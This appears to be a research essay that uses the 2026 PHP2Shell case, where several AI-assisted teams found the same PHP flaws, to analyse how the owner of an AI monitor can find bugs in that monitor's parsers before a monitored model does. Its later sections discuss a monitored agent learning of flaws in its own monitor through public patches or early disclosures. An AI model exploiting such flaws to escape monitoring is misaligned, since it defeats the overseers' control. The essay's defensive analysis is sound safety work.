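OKDiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* relays timelines from the two companies, Calif and Wiz, and says that almost every version since PHP 5.4 had at least one of the flaws. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* reports the PHP maintainers' account. Together they give this sequence:

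| Date in 2026 | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif starts auditing PHP, using OpenAI's models | Calif, PHP |
| 1 August | Ryan Austin of Calif finds several ways to attack PHP | Calif |
| 11 August | Calif reports the first flaw, and OpenAI independently reports the same cause | PHP |
| 14 August | Calif sends a working demonstration, which PHP confirms the next day | Calif |
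| 19 August | Wiz, which Google owns, finds its first bug | Wiz |
| 21 August | Calif sends a second report | Calif |
| 24 August | Wiz reports a different way to attack PHP | Wiz, PHP |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports another | PHP |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fix, a day earlier than planned | PHP |

Austin, under the name Ryan A., had published the bug in PHP's deserialisation function in May. Wiz found its bug by accident. According to UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, a summary of a report in TIME, Wiz's researcher Sagi Tzadik had asked an AI agent whether a known WordPress weakness also worked against Drupal, another website program. Eight hours later the agent reported that the weakness didn't work against Drupal, but that PHP itself had a problem. Tzadik at first thought the model had made a mistake.

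The accounts differ on several points, including the date of Tzadik's experiment. UA.News puts it in early August, while Wiz's own timeline gives 19 August. Wiz's date is probably more reliable, but on either date Wiz was less than three weeks behind Calif.

OpenAI credits Calif with finding one flaw and Wiz with finding both, according to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (2026), but Calif's timeline includes two reports. This is probably because the researchers reported ways of attacking PHP, several of which had the same cause, and the maintainers later grouped them under two catalogue numbers.

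The first flaw, an out-of-memory bug, was also partly known. The PHP Foundation, which funds the language's development, hired outside experts to audit PHP in 2024, and one of PHP's developers noticed signs of the flaw while fixing the problems they found. In *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025), the foundation wrote that the developers had addressed all identified issues. That is consistent with the developer's account if the flaw was not among the auditors' own findings. The maintainers knew of no way to attack the flaw and gave priority to clearer problems. Tzadik told WIRED that no attacker could have used it, "at least, not a human one", according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*.

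### The leak and the attacks

The catalogue numbers began circulating online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, according to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). The leak contained no technical details, but PHP moved the release forward by a day, to 14:00 on 21 October. Calif then posted a video of its attack by mistake. At 07:41 on release day, more than six hours early, the security company Chainguard published software containing the fix, which gave attackers a compiled copy to study.

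At least one attacker seems to have known of the flaws before the leak. Richter (2026), in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*, quotes Amazon's finding that someone had tried to exploit them against one of its decoy servers on 17 October. Amazon doesn't know how that attacker learned of them. The attacker may have been given the details privately or found the flaws independently.

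According to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*, the Foundation's director, Elizabeth Barron, said no exploitation had been reported before the fix. That conflicts with Amazon's finding unless she meant only successful attacks. Richter also quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, who reported thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions.

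Few of these attempts seem to have worked. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins about three weeks later. One reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, is that attackers need to know the exact version and build of PHP to take full control. *php2shell*, by the security company Hacktron, describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol each adapted a working exploit to a new target within about six hours, while three open models failed.

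### Do separate searches find the same bugs?

If different searchers tend to find the same bugs, an owner's search will remove most of what an attacker would have found. Older studies suggested that this overlap was small. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and estimated that 15 to 20 per cent were discovered independently by at least two parties within a year. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied about 200 privately held exploits and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws they used each year. The lower figure may be because people who keep exploits secret prefer bugs that others are unlikely to find.

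Those figures describe searches by people, and nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for AI systems. PHP's maintainers handled more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unreproducible reports after July, according to @IT, but the total doesn't show how many were duplicates.

PHP2Shell suggests that the overlap may now be larger, since Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all reported closely related flaws within two weeks. But it is a single case, and it drew attention partly because several teams had found the same thing. The searches also weren't fully independent, because Calif and Wiz both used GPT-5.6 Sol, though Wiz also used Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Teams using the same model may find the same bugs because they share its strengths and blind spots.

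A shared model is less of a problem for a monitor's owner, who wants to know what one particular model would find. Mythos Preview kept returning to the same two vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Firefox test, which is a hint that a single model repeats itself. The owner still has to direct the search well. Austin cautions that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts", and a consultant quoted by ITPro notes that a person decided where Calif's model should look.

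The effect of overlap is easy to calculate. For each bug *i*, let *mᵢ* be the chance that the monitored model would find it and *oᵢ* the chance that the owner finds and fixes it first. If these chances are independent for any given bug, the expected number of bugs left for the model to find is:

Σ mᵢ(1 − oᵢ)

Suppose a decoder has 20 usable bugs and the model has a 0.1 chance of finding each one (these numbers are invented). If the owner doesn't search for bugs, the model would find two on average. If the owner searches first and has a 0.5 chance of finding each bug, it would remove ten on average, and the model would still find an average of one.

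Now suppose that five bugs are easy and 15 are hard. The model has a 0.4 chance of finding each easy bug and no chance of finding the hard ones, so without the owner's search it would again find two on average. If the owner has a 0.95 chance of finding each easy bug and a 0.35 chance of finding each hard one, it still removes ten on average. Those ten include nearly all of the bugs the model could find, so the model would find only 5 × 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.1, on average.

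### Fixing takes longer than finding

Calif took two days to find its first attacks on PHP, and the maintainers took 71 days to release a fix after its first report. The fix changed nearly 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code, according to VietNamNet's *Công ty của kỹ sư người Việt phát hiện lỗ hổng*. In 2024, each proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to other people's extensions, and the maintainers could not agree on one. They have since called the delay an organisational failure.

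During such a delay, overlap in what different teams find helps the attacker. If three teams can find related flaws within weeks, an attacker might also find them before the fix is ready.

Fixes are often slow. When Anthropic first described the bugs Mythos Preview had found, developers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of them. No Android device had a fix for the Dolby flaw behind the Pixel 9 exploit until 139 days after Google Project Zero reported it. The AIxCC results suggest that AI can help write patches faster, but maintainers still have to test them and agree on the design.

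Many users then wait to install the fix. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) cites an estimate from the security company Censys that more than half of about 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched in mid-November. About 73 per cent of PHP installations had been running versions that no longer had normal support. PHP provided fixes for some of these versions, but only as source code that users had to compile.

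Attackers can also work backwards from a published fix to find the bug. Searchlight Cyber says attackers were exploiting its WordPress flaw less than two days after the patch came out. A monitored model with internet access could read a public patch too.

The owner of a monitor has an easier job than PHP's users as a whole, because it controls every copy of its own software and can prepare to update them within hours. If no fix exists, it can pause the agents. Britain took 32 government services offline over PHP2Shell, largely as a precaution. Pausing some agents would usually be less disruptive than that.

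OpenAI has proposed giving selected organisations details of critical flaws before the public hears of them, in some cases including working exploits, according to Help Net Security. These early warnings may help a monitor's owner, but if one of those organisations uses AI agents for security work, an agent could learn of a flaw in its own monitor before the owner has fixed it.

### Small parsers and large dependencies

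The 2024 audit of PHP shows why it is hard to search a large program for bugs. According to PHP Architect's *PHP Security in 2025* (2025), the auditors had two months to examine hundreds of thousands of lines of C code, and a complete audit would have taken years. So they concentrated on the most exposed parts, including the code that parses JSON and web headers. The PHP2Shell flaws were in the memory handling beneath those parts.

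AI makes such searches faster, but searching more code still costs more. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost less than $20 per run on average. Suppose a run costs $20, covers 1,000 lines and has a 3 per cent chance of finding any given bug in them. A hundred runs on a 1,000-line parser would cost $2,000 and find a given bug with probability 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Searching 500,000 lines as thoroughly would cost $1 million.

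These invented figures are too optimistic for both programs, because repeated runs of the same model tend to miss the same bugs. They are especially optimistic for the larger program, where a flaw like those in PHP2Shell can depend on several distant pieces of code that no single run examines together.

A small parser is also easier to repair. If only one company uses it, nobody has to preserve compatibility with outside extensions or coordinate a secret release. The company can change the parser and the transcript writer on the same day.

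However, the owner has to count everything the parser relies on. A ten-line parser written in PHP would still run on PHP's engine, with whatever flaws the engine had. PHP also relies on other software, and shortly after PHP2Shell, PHP's maintainers had to update their Windows version because it included a flawed copy of Brotli, a decompression library. According to the *News Archive*, a website could expose Brotli through a networking component if its developer, or a library the developer used, had turned on automatic decompression. A developer could easily have turned it on without knowing Brotli was there.

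Similarly, the owner of a monitor whose log collector supports dozens of formats could search the collector's own code thoroughly and still miss a bug in a library that another library loads. Removing unused features takes less work than searching them for bugs.

### Searching again for each new model

A search with today's models misses the bugs those models can't recognise. In the example with easy and hard bugs, suppose a later model still has a 0.4 chance of finding each easy bug but now has a 0.2 chance of finding each hard one. On average, it would find about 2 bugs that the owner's original search missed, up from 0.1.

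PHP's next security release suggests how many bugs can remain in a large program. In November 2026 it fixed 18 catalogued vulnerabilities and more than 100 other bugs, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*. The article's description of the release repeats the two PHP2Shell flaws, so some of the 18 may not have been new. But at least one affected servers that already had October's fix, in unusual configurations only. Jake Williams, a security consultant, told WIRED that "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit". A small parser should run out of easily found bugs much sooner than PHP.

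A company can have each new model search the monitor for bugs before letting that model work as an agent. If the search takes two weeks, the model's use is delayed by two weeks plus the time needed to fix any bugs found. The company can shorten the delay by searching the ingestion stage first, then keeping the model away from sensitive work until the rest is done.
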